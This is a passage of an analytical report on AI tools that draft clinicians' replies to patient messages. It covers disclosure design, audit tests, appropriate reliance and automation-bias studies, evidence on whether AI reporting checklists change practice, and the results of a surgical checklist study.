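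An investigator can test what caused a recommendation by running the logged prompt twenty times as it was and twenty times with the old note about the ulcer added. Repeated runs are needed because a single pair of drafts could differ by chance. If the tool recommends ibuprofen in 18 runs without the note and in none with it, the missing note caused the recommendation. If it recommends ibuprofen equally often in both, sending the model more notes won't fix the fault. This test takes too long for someone answering messages, but it is worth doing after a serious error.

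### Where each disclosure belongs

| Reader | What the reader gets | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI committee or buyer | A card with the tool's inputs, versions, error rates and untested uses | Before purchase, and before each update goes live |
| Clinician | The notes that the tool read, and the chart text behind important claims | Above and beside the draft, before she can send it |
| Patient | A notice of AI's part in the reply, who reviewed it, and how to reach a person | At the top of the message, in the patient's language |
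| Investigator | The full prompt, draft and edits, with any reasoning the model wrote | In the log, after an error or complaint |

Clinicians should be able to open the card from the draft, but it shouldn't appear on every message. The model's written reasoning should stay in the log by default, because a persuasive explanation might make a clinician less likely to check the chart. For messages about forms and appointments, the hospital could leave out the links to save space.

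### Testing the disclosures

For the drafting tool, the hospital could require that all three disclosures be accurate and that the people who receive them can understand them. An auditor checks this before rollout and after every major update:

1. She compares the buyer's card with the tool's log and the hospital's own test results. The card fails if it gives the wrong version, omits any part of the chart that the tool reads, or reports an error rate that the hospital's results rule out. It also fails if the AI committee can't point to a decision for which it used the card.
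2. She takes 300 drafts and compares the line above each one with the logged prompt. She also opens one link in each draft. The disclosure fails if any line is wrong or any linked entry doesn't support its sentence. By the rule of three, a clean result still allows a true error rate of up to 1% for each.
3. She shows 20 clinicians a draft in the normal inbox, then hides it and asks which notes the tool had read. The line fails if more than two answer wrongly. This would almost certainly catch a line that half of clinicians overlook, but it could easily pass one that 15% overlook.
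4. She checks 300 sent replies that contain AI-written text. The patient notice fails if it is missing from any of them. She also asks 20 patients, including some who don't write in English, whether software helped with the reply and how they could reach a person. The notice fails if more than two can't answer both questions.

The hospital should also count how often clinicians open the card and the links, which would give it the evidence that ONC lacked. If hardly anyone has opened the links after six months, the hospital should redesign or remove them. Until then, it shouldn't describe them to a regulator as a safeguard.

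## What would it mean to design for trust?

Trust is a state of the person who uses a tool, so a supplier can increase it without fixing any of the tool's errors. A clinician can trust a drafting tool without opening any of its disclosures, and Ning and colleagues warn that an LLM's confident, professional tone can earn unwarranted trust from lay users. Trust is therefore an odd item on a checklist, because a hospital should want to increase it only if the tool deserves it. Reducing harm, by contrast, is nearly always desirable.

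### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, that trust in institutions is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well. Savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less. Opinion polls don't help people decide whom to trust, because they record attitudes, which people can hold whatever the evidence. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but a patient couldn't use that result to decide whether to believe her own doctor.

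In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls "more trust" a stupid aim. She would rather people trusted only the trustworthy, judging them on competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. She might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a clinician might reasonably trust AI drafts about school forms but not about medicines.

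O'Neill also thinks that people who want trust should make themselves vulnerable. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without questions. A supplier could similarly refund its fee for any month in which the error rate exceeds the contract's limit. Clinicians who can't inspect the software could understand that offer, though it would mean little if the refund were small.

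A tool can't help doctors who don't trust it enough to use it. At UW Health, physicians at first used only 17.5% of the drafts, and the rest saved them no time. Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to an LLM did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the LLM alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. Distrust may not fully explain this result, since many of the doctors had little practice prompting an LLM.

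O'Neill's argument can accommodate this objection because she also counts misplaced mistrust as a mistake. Her example is parents who refused the MMR vaccine. In a lecture published online by the University of Cambridge, she adds that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete. A hospital will never get proof that a tool makes no mistakes. But the objection is a reason to make good drafts easier to recognise, not to persuade clinicians to accept more drafts of every kind.

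### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | The clinician accepts the advice | The clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: she loses the benefit |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient | Appropriate reliance |

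Automation bias is one cause of the over-reliance in the bottom left cell. A hospital that tracks only how many drafts clinicians use counts that cell together with the one above it, so it can't tell appropriate use from over-reliance.

Suppose the tool writes 1,000 drafts, of which 20 contain a harmful error. The supplier then adds a fluent explanation above each draft, and clinicians start to use more of them:

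| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts used, out of 980 | 600 | 800 |
| Harmful drafts used, out of 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Share of all drafts used | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| Share of all drafts handled appropriately | 61.6% | 80.6% |

Use has risen and clinicians have handled a larger share of drafts appropriately, but ten more patients have received a harmful draft. The overall share does not show this increase because there are 49 sound drafts for every harmful one.

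Clinicians also make mistakes when they write their own replies. If 2% of those replies were harmful, the total number of harmful replies would rise from about 12 to about 18. The explanations would reduce harm only if more than about 4.8% of clinicians' own replies were harmful. A hospital therefore has to measure the two rows of the reliance table separately and know how well clinicians do without the tool.

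### How the public uses medical advice from AI

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers, and an LLM had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the LLM's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the LLM's answers from the doctors', and they rated the low-accuracy LLM answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The ratings are opinions about how an answer reads, so they don't show what people would do with the advice.

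Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured people's decisions instead. They gave 623 lay people 12 photographs each and asked whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-reading AI classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level, while others also read an explanation written by an LLM.

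| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with an LLM's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy still rose by 7.7 points with the explanations and 4.8 without them, but the difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant. If these effects stayed the same, the explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

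But average accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm about a harmless mole. Errors with the drafting tool are also unequal, since a clinician who rejects a sound draft loses a few minutes, while one who accepts a harmful draft may injure a patient.

People can fail to benefit from an accurate model even when they don't over-rely on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

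When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. People using an LLM were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that the advantage disappeared during conversations with participants. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of these conversations. The participant's first message left out important information in 16 of 30 sampled conversations across the three models. Participants also often left correct suggestions out of their final answers.

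Greater trust alone wouldn't have fixed this. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so a person who believed everything would have accepted roughly two wrong suggestions for every right one. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But neither the models' scores when tested alone nor a test with simulated patients predicted how well people would do with them, so hospitals need to test a patient-facing tool with real people.

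### Do doctors do better?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

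Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

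The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The advice also contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the trial is good evidence that trained doctors can follow bad advice even when they are free to ignore it.

Xu and colleagues found a more reassuring result when they asked 153 primary care physicians to identify skin conditions from photographs. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy. However, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI's opinion, so bad advice had little room to lower it. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students were more likely than the physicians to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that clinical experience offers some protection.

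In another 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored just under 90%.

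These gains came with some losses. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's opinions, so some decisions got worse even with a generally accurate AI.

### Which interface choices help?

Lay people in Xu's trial lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong, even though they could see its confidence level. Every group saw it, so the trial can't show whether people would have done worse without it. A confidence display is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the drafts marked "95% confident" are sound. A hospital can check this by counting how many are. Even then, a clinician couldn't tell from one number for a whole draft whether to doubt the sentence about ibuprofen.

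**An AI tool could ask for the clinician's view before showing its own.** When physicians in Xu's trial saw the AI's opinion and an LLM's explanation before giving their own answer, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Zewe suggests in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that users commit to a hypothesis before the AI offers other possibilities.

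In Everett's trial, by contrast, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two findings are compatible because deferring to an AI that is usually right raises the average score but makes clinicians less likely to catch its mistakes.

Who answers first can also affect the model. In a sample of 58 of Everett's cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. As with a model that checks drafts, the software should therefore withhold the clinician's answer until the model has written its own.

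The drafting tool would save no time if clinicians had to write a full reply before seeing its draft. The software could instead prompt them for a few words of advice before it shows a draft about symptoms or medicines, and skip this step for school forms. Nobody seems to have tested this compromise.

The closest evidence on highlighting doubtful passages comes from heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the AI. In Xu's trial, lay people who saw heat maps lost 15.3 points when the AI was wrong, about the same as those who saw only the prediction. Unlike highlights on doubtful passages, though, heat maps don't show where the AI is likely to be wrong.

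Explanations of this kind can also raise trust without showing that it is deserved. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy, which is a better reason to use explanations than a gain in trust.

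Highlights could backfire if clinicians stop reading the rest of the draft. Suppose reviewers miss 14 of 20 harmful errors without highlights, and with highlights they fix the marked errors but overlook the others. If the software marks 12 errors, 8 get through instead of 14. If it marks only 5, 15 get through. In this worst case, the software has to mark more than 30% of the errors to help. The better of the two omission checkers in Fox's study caught 36.9%, only slightly above that threshold.

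Qazi's trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the 20 hours of training helped, only that they weren't enough. A course that mainly teaches staff how to save time with drafts may lead them to accept more bad drafts as well as more good ones.

A tool designed for trust would give clinicians feedback on its past accuracy. They can't learn its error rate from experience, because they don't notice all its errors. If a clinician uses 20 drafts a week, 2% are harmful and she misses 70% of those, she will notice one about every eight weeks. The tool will seem to have an error rate of 0.6% when the true rate is 2%.

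The hospital could correct this impression by showing results from its own audits next to the draft, such as "Reviewers found harmful errors in 9 of the last 300 drafts about medicines." These results are specific to the task, as O'Neill recommends. The argument for showing them is good, but researchers still need to test in trials whether doing so helps clinicians catch more errors.

### The test for the drafting tool

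The hospital could require clinicians to stop at least 90% of harmful drafts, the same minimum as in the accountability test, and to use at least half of the sound ones. The hospital can choose a different minimum for sound drafts, depending on how much time the tool must save to justify its cost.

1. The auditor repeats the planted-error test for accountability, but now also records what clinicians do with the sound drafts. The tool fails if clinicians miss more than 10% of the harmful errors, or if they use fewer than half of the sound drafts. Clinicians who approved everything would fail the first part, and clinicians who deleted everything would fail the second.
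2. Before the supplier changes how drafts appear on the screen, the auditor randomly assigns clinicians to the old or new version, with 200 harmful drafts in each group. The new version fails if clinicians miss more than 10% of the errors, or significantly more than with the old version, however many more drafts they use. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 10% to 20%, or somewhat less if a few clinicians account for most of the misses.

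If clinicians reject too many sound drafts, the hospital should find out why before it encourages them to use more. The clinicians may have noticed a fault that the reviewers missed, or the drafts may be correct but too long.

A satisfaction survey can't replace this test, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. At least 95% of the physicians in each of Everett's groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, although some of their decisions had got worse. Most physicians in Biro's simulation considered the drafts safe, even though they had left errors in them. In the 1,000-draft example, satisfaction would probably have risen after the supplier added the explanations, because clinicians were saving more time. A survey is still a good way to learn that the screen is slow or the drafts sound cold, but its score shouldn't count towards passing the tool.

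## Are the checklists followed, and do they change what people do?

A checklist can lead people to write more complete documents, or to build, buy and use tools differently. There is a lot of evidence on documents, and most of it is disappointing. Reporting has improved slowly and unevenly, and asking authors to fill in a form has done little by itself. There is much less evidence on decisions about tools, but in the best-known experiment, telling software developers to consider a code of ethics had no observable effect on their choices.

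### Ethical principles in hospital AI research

In 2021, three years before its guidance on large multimodal models, the World Health Organization published its first guidance on AI for health, which set out six principles. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 publications on hospital AI, up to December 2023, to see how they dealt with those principles. Two reviewers searched each text for keywords and judged whether it discussed a principle in depth or only mentioned it. A paper that only called equity important counted as a brief mention, while one that described a way to reduce bias counted as in depth.

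The average paper discussed 2.0 principles in depth before the guidance came out and 2.0 afterwards.

| WHO principle | Discussed in depth, all 673 publications | Discussed in depth, 44 studies that developed a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
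| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

The right-hand column is more informative because it covers researchers who had a tool they could change. Of the 44 studies, 35 discussed at least one principle in depth, but the researchers rarely put the principles into practice. One exception was a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, whose developers built in a display of how much each measurement influenced the prediction over time. Only three studies discussed responsibility in depth.

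Sixty of the 673 publications dealt with generative AI, and they were similar to the rest. They discussed equity and autonomy most often and tended to mention safety only briefly, which is surprising because generative AI can produce false information. None of the 44 development studies had reached routine care, so the review can't show how suppliers of tools now in use have behaved.

The guidance may have worked even though the average didn't change, because Ihaddouchen and colleagues included only papers that mentioned at least one principle. Suppose that 20 of every 100 hospital AI papers discussed ethics before the guidance, covering two principles each, and that 40 did so afterwards. If the 20 additional papers covered one principle each, the average would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 even though twice as many papers discussed ethics.

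A higher average wouldn't have proved that the guidance worked, either. Medical AI research grew quickly after 2021, ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and researchers had written some of the "after" papers before WHO published the guidance. Any of these could have moved the average up or down. Isolating the effect of the guidance would require a similar group of researchers who never received it, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't have.

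### Public documents on AI devices

The same caution applies to medical devices. In 2021, FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for machine learning in devices. FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it clears, so outsiders can check whether the summaries changed after the principles came out. One scale gives a summary one point for each of 17 facts it reports about a model's development and performance. On that scale, 1,012 summaries up to December 2024 averaged 3.3 points. Those from after the 2021 principles scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones, but most of the 17 facts are still missing.

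The total also hides changes in opposite directions. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared from 2021 to July 2023:

| What the company reported or published | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 onwards (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
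| Test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern within the later period. They checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on the six FUTURE-AI principles. Evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5% of summaries, while evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The chance that a summary covered three or more principles hardly changed from year to year.

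Perhaps companies write about whatever regulators and journals are currently discussing and drop something else. This is only a guess, since the mix of devices also changed. But it's a good reason to look at individual items as well as totals, because a checklist that draws attention to bias could draw it away from safety.

Salih and colleagues started with 1,105 summaries, set aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence, and scored the other 519. They report that 24.7% of the scored summaries had no evidence for any principle. This understates the problem because it leaves out the 586. Including those, 714 of the 1,105 summaries, or about 65%, had no evidence.

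If a public summary omits a test, the company may still have run it and reported it to FDA in confidential files. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device can make little use of an unpublished test unless the supplier agrees to share it.

### Do researchers follow the reporting checklists?

CONSORT-AI is a reporting checklist for randomised trials of AI, published in September 2020. It adds 14 items about AI to the 37 in CONSORT, the general checklist for trials. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials and found that the median trial satisfied 90% of the items. Much of that 90% comes from general items that trial authors have known for years. Only 20% of the trials reported which version of the algorithm they used. Readers who don't know the version can't tell whether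 a hospital is buying the tool that the researchers tested.

Trials of generative AI look much worse. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, applied the 14 AI items to 74 trial reports:

- 23.0% gave full details of the version.
- 36.5% fully reported an analysis of the AI's errors, or explained why there was none.
- 12.2% fully described how the trial obtained and selected the AI's input.
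- None fully explained how the trial dealt with poor or missing input.

Some of the difference comes from stricter marking by Ko and colleagues, who split each item into several questions and counted it as reported only if the paper answered all of them. On the item about how people and the AI handled the input, 33.8% of papers did so, although the average paper answered 68.7% of the questions. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied when it didn't apply. We therefore can't conclude from the two sets of scores that researchers have become more careless.

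Some items also fit generative AI badly. CONSORT-AI's developers had scans and heart traces in mind, where researchers can set a minimum image quality in advance. In a chatbot trial, the input is whatever a patient types, such as "it's worse again". Researchers could report how they handled vague messages, but the relevant item doesn't require it. Only 27.0% of the reports included the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer. Better compliance wouldn't fix this, because no item requires the prompt.

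In both reviews, papers that cited CONSORT-AI were more complete. Martindale and colleagues found a median completeness of 96% for trials that cited it and 84% for trials that cited no reporting guideline. Among the generative AI trials, the nine reports that cited it covered 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the other 65. But each team chose whether to cite it, and careful teams are probably more likely both to look for a checklist and to report details such as the version number. The checklist may have helped, but we would expect similar figures even if it had no effect.

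Newer checklists have had less time to affect reporting. TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, compared 124 radiology studies from before that date with 122 from the five months after it. Reporting did not improve overall, and the share of studies that published their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This doesn't show that TRIPOD-LLM caused the fall, because many of the later papers were probably already finished when it came out, and other things about the studies had changed too. An increase of the same size would have been equally hard to interpret.

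A longer follow-up of a related guideline was no more encouraging. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) examined 522 abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedics, published in the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI came out. Before the guideline, 18.7% gave a margin of error for the model's performance, compared with 16.6% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. No abstract in either period met all four criteria that Singh checked. One person did all the scoring, and the full papers may have reported details that their abstracts left out.

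Nobody appears to have compared papers from before and after CHART was published. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, which followed CHART, states that completing the checklist didn't validate the study's evaluation method.

It may be too early to judge the AI checklists. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* used an LLM to score 21,041 trial reports against the original 1996 CONSORT checklist and found steady but incomplete improvement since then. If AI checklists follow the same path, studies with five or 18 months of follow-up would miss most of the change. But improvement that slow would be of little help for a technology whose models are replaced every few months.

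The number of checklists may also be part of the problem. Chew and Ngiam (2026) argue in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* that developers face so many long, overlapping documents that they may overlook the practices that matter most. They haven't tested this. Their remedy was to combine 30 existing frameworks into a new one.

### Two randomised trials with different results

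Randomised trials avoid the problems of comparing papers from before and after a checklist was introduced, or careful authors with careless ones. Researchers have run such trials on reporting checklists, but not on the ones for generative AI.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (IICARus; Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a mandatory checklist for reports of animal experiments. The journal PLOS ONE requested a completed ARRIVE checklist for a random half of 1,689 submitted manuscripts. Among the accepted papers, none in either group complied fully. Only one of ARRIVE's 38 components improved. The share of papers that described how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

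*Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial report* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) describes the COBWEB trial, in which 41 master's and doctoral students wrote parts of the methods section of a trial report from real protocols. For half of the parts, an online tool showed them what the CONSORT item required, with the key points and an example of good reporting. Those parts scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 5.0 for parts written without the tool, a difference of 2.1 points (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7).

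Several things may explain why the writing aid helped and the form didn't:

The students saw the advice while they were writing, whereas the animal researchers got the form after finishing their manuscripts, when the easiest response was to fill in page numbers and send it back.

The difference may depend on whether the writers had the facts to report. The students had a protocol that contained the information, so they only needed to know what to include. An animal researcher who never randomised the animals can't add randomisation to the paper afterwards. The one component that improved concerned housing, which fits this explanation because a laboratory nearly always knows how it houses its animals.

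An example in the instructions shows authors what a complete answer looks like. Authors can satisfy a form that asks for a page number by pointing to almost any sentence on the subject.

The COBWEB study tested a writing aid under good conditions. The students had set aside a session for the task and knew that they were in a study. Busy authors might skip the same advice, so the aid's effect at a real journal could be smaller.

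Full compliance with ARRIVE is a strict test. If 95% of papers met each of 38 components, independently of the others, only about 14% would meet all of them. But this strictness can't be the main explanation, since compliance with individual components barely improved either.

A third trial supports the point about timing. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) gave authors a checklist tailored to their type of trial when journals asked for revisions. The papers didn't become meaningfully more complete. By then the authors had already written the paper and had reviewers' comments to answer, so they may have treated the checklist as just another form to attach.

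These trials also cast doubt on the common recommendation that journals make checklists mandatory at submission. Singh suggests this and cites earlier work in which it improved reporting. But one of those studies compared a surgical journal's papers before and after the journal introduced the rule, so it can't rule out other causes. IICARus, a randomised trial of a similar policy, found almost no effect. A journal that wants better papers probably needs someone to check each completed checklist against the manuscript and return the submission if the two don't match. Of the 52 journals in Martindale's review, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

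For the drafting tool, a hospital could copy the better design by giving the supplier's staff a model card template with an example beside each entry while they are still building the tool. The example for "Which parts of the chart does the tool read?" might be "All diagnoses since 2010, current medicines and the last five notes." An engineer who has to write "only the most recent note" beside that example might notice the weakness in time to fix it.

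### Do hospitals check their tools?

Governance checklists call for hospitals to test AI on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a 2023 national survey, that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked them for accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models or had high operating margins were more likely to do these checks. A hospital with little money that buys its models arguably needs local checks more, since it knows less about the models.

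Other surveys also found that hospitals assessed accuracy more often than bias, though the rates varied. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one in which 70.7% of hospitals using AI assessed accuracy and 56.9% assessed bias. In another, 47.4% of hospitals did no accuracy assessment and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. The surveys differed in their questions and hospitals, so the figures don't show a trend. ONC's survey figures for 2024 are higher still. About four in five hospitals that used predictive AI checked it for accuracy, and about three in four checked it for bias.

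The higher figures are self-reported, and a hospital could answer yes after testing one model on a few hundred patients. They also cover predictive models, such as sepsis alerts, which are easier to check than drafted text because the patient either develops sepsis or doesn't. Most importantly, they don't show whether hospitals acted on the results. A hospital that found a tool worked less well for some groups of patients and kept it unchanged would give the same answer as one that switched it off.

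A survey would be more useful if it asked hospitals which tools they had restricted, changed or rejected in the past year because of a local test. If hardly any could name one, either the tools are very good or the tests don't affect decisions.

### Do developers decide differently?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports one of the few experiments on this question. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, sets out duties such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios with an ethical problem. They told some participants to consider the code and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

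The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 168 people in two equal groups, if half of the control group chose the ethical option in a yes-or-no scenario, a comparison would reliably detect a rise to about 71% but often miss a rise to 60%. The scenarios also had no deadlines or managers, which could have made the code's effect look smaller or larger than it would be at work. For example, people may behave better on paper than at work, which would leave the code little room to improve their answers.

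The code is also more like a list of principles than a checklist of design requirements. A developer wouldn't know from "avoid harm" to send the model older notes, for example. So the result is better evidence against reminding people of values than against asking them to run a specific test.

In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021), engineers thought aloud while they worked on a problem with ethically doubtful data. Some of them had a datasheet, a structured description of where the data came from and what they were for, and it helped them notice the ethical issues. The study was small, and engineers who notice a problem may still not change the product. The result is consistent with COBWEB, which also gave people specific information while they worked. No later experiment appears to have tested whether a checklist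 changes the healthcare AI that a company releases.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, studied how a fairness checklist might work inside a company by designing one with 48 practitioners. Participants said that individuals pushed for fairness work on their own initiative, often against pressure to release a product quickly. They thought a checklist could turn these improvised efforts into a regular process and support the people who raised concerns. They also warned that staff might treat difficult questions as boxes to tick unless the checklist fit into teams' existing work and had the organisation's backing.

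These are the opinions of participants who helped write the checklist, so they aren't evidence that it made any product fairer. They do suggest a way a checklist could work even if people learn nothing from it.

### Principles, and the standing to object

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt explains why principles that work in medicine may not work in software. Beauchamp and Childress's four principles have a whole profession behind them. AI development, he argues, lacks four things that medicine has:

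1. *Common aims and duties to the people affected.* A doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer also answers to an employer who wants to sell the product.
2. *A professional history and shared norms.* Doctors have long traditions of what good practice looks like, while software developers come from many backgrounds and build very different things.
3. *Proven methods for turning principles into practice.* Medicine has worked out over decades what respect for autonomy requires, such as procedures for informed consent. Developers have few settled equivalents.
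4. *Strong legal and professional accountability.* A doctor can lose her licence. A developer who ignores a principle usually faces no comparable penalty.

The evidence on AI documents fits this argument well, especially the third point. Researchers who develop tools often discuss transparency or equity at length but rarely build anything to achieve either. The argument is less convincing for a hospital than for its supplier, because the hospital's clinicians have duties to patients and can lose their licences. England's rule that clinical safety officers must be registered clinicians also brings some of medicine's accountability into the software company.

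The defence of checklists starts from Madaio's findings. Suppose an engineer at the drafting tool's supplier realises that the model never receives older notes. Without a checklist, she has to persuade her manager to delay the launch over a problem no customer has reported, and she may look difficult. If the release checklist includes the item "Tested on patients whose relevant history appears only in older notes", she can point to an empty box, which gives her standing to raise a fault she already knew about. The manager then has to pay for the test or sign a statement that the company didn't do it.

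The defence of checklists doesn't really contradict Mittelstadt's claim that principles aren't enough. How much a checklist helps the engineer depends on what happens if an item is left blank. If the manager can write "Not applicable" and nobody asks why, the checklist hasn't helped her, and the record may make the product look safer than it is. She is in a much stronger position if a hospital's contract requires the test result, or if a safety officer outside her team can stop the release.

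Nobody seems to have measured whether checklists give staff this kind of support, but a large supplier could. It could give a random half of its product teams a release checklist with specific tests, then record in both halves how many safety concerns staff raised, how many led to a change in the software, and how many managers overruled. If the teams with the checklist raised more concerns but changed nothing, the company would know that staff lacked the authority to act on them.

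## When have checklists in medicine improved patient outcomes?

A checklist used during treatment has a better chance of preventing harm than a form researchers fill in months later, because staff can act on it at once. But results have varied widely. Complications fell sharply in eight hospitals that adopted a surgical checklist, and again in a randomised trial in Norway. When nearly every hospital in Ontario adopted a surgical checklist, deaths barely changed. In India, a childbirth checklist improved care but did not reduce deaths or serious complications.

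### Surgery in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist had 19 items when researchers first tested it. The surgical team confirms them aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves, check the patient's identity and allergies, confirm that the patient received antibiotics within the last hour, and count the sponges at the end.

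*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before hospitals introduced a surgical checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a university centre in Seattle to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The researchers also recorded how often staff took all six safety steps in a set that included assessing the patient's airway and giving antibiotics on time.

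| Hospital | Patients who got all six steps, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| Site 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| Site 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| Site 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| Site 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
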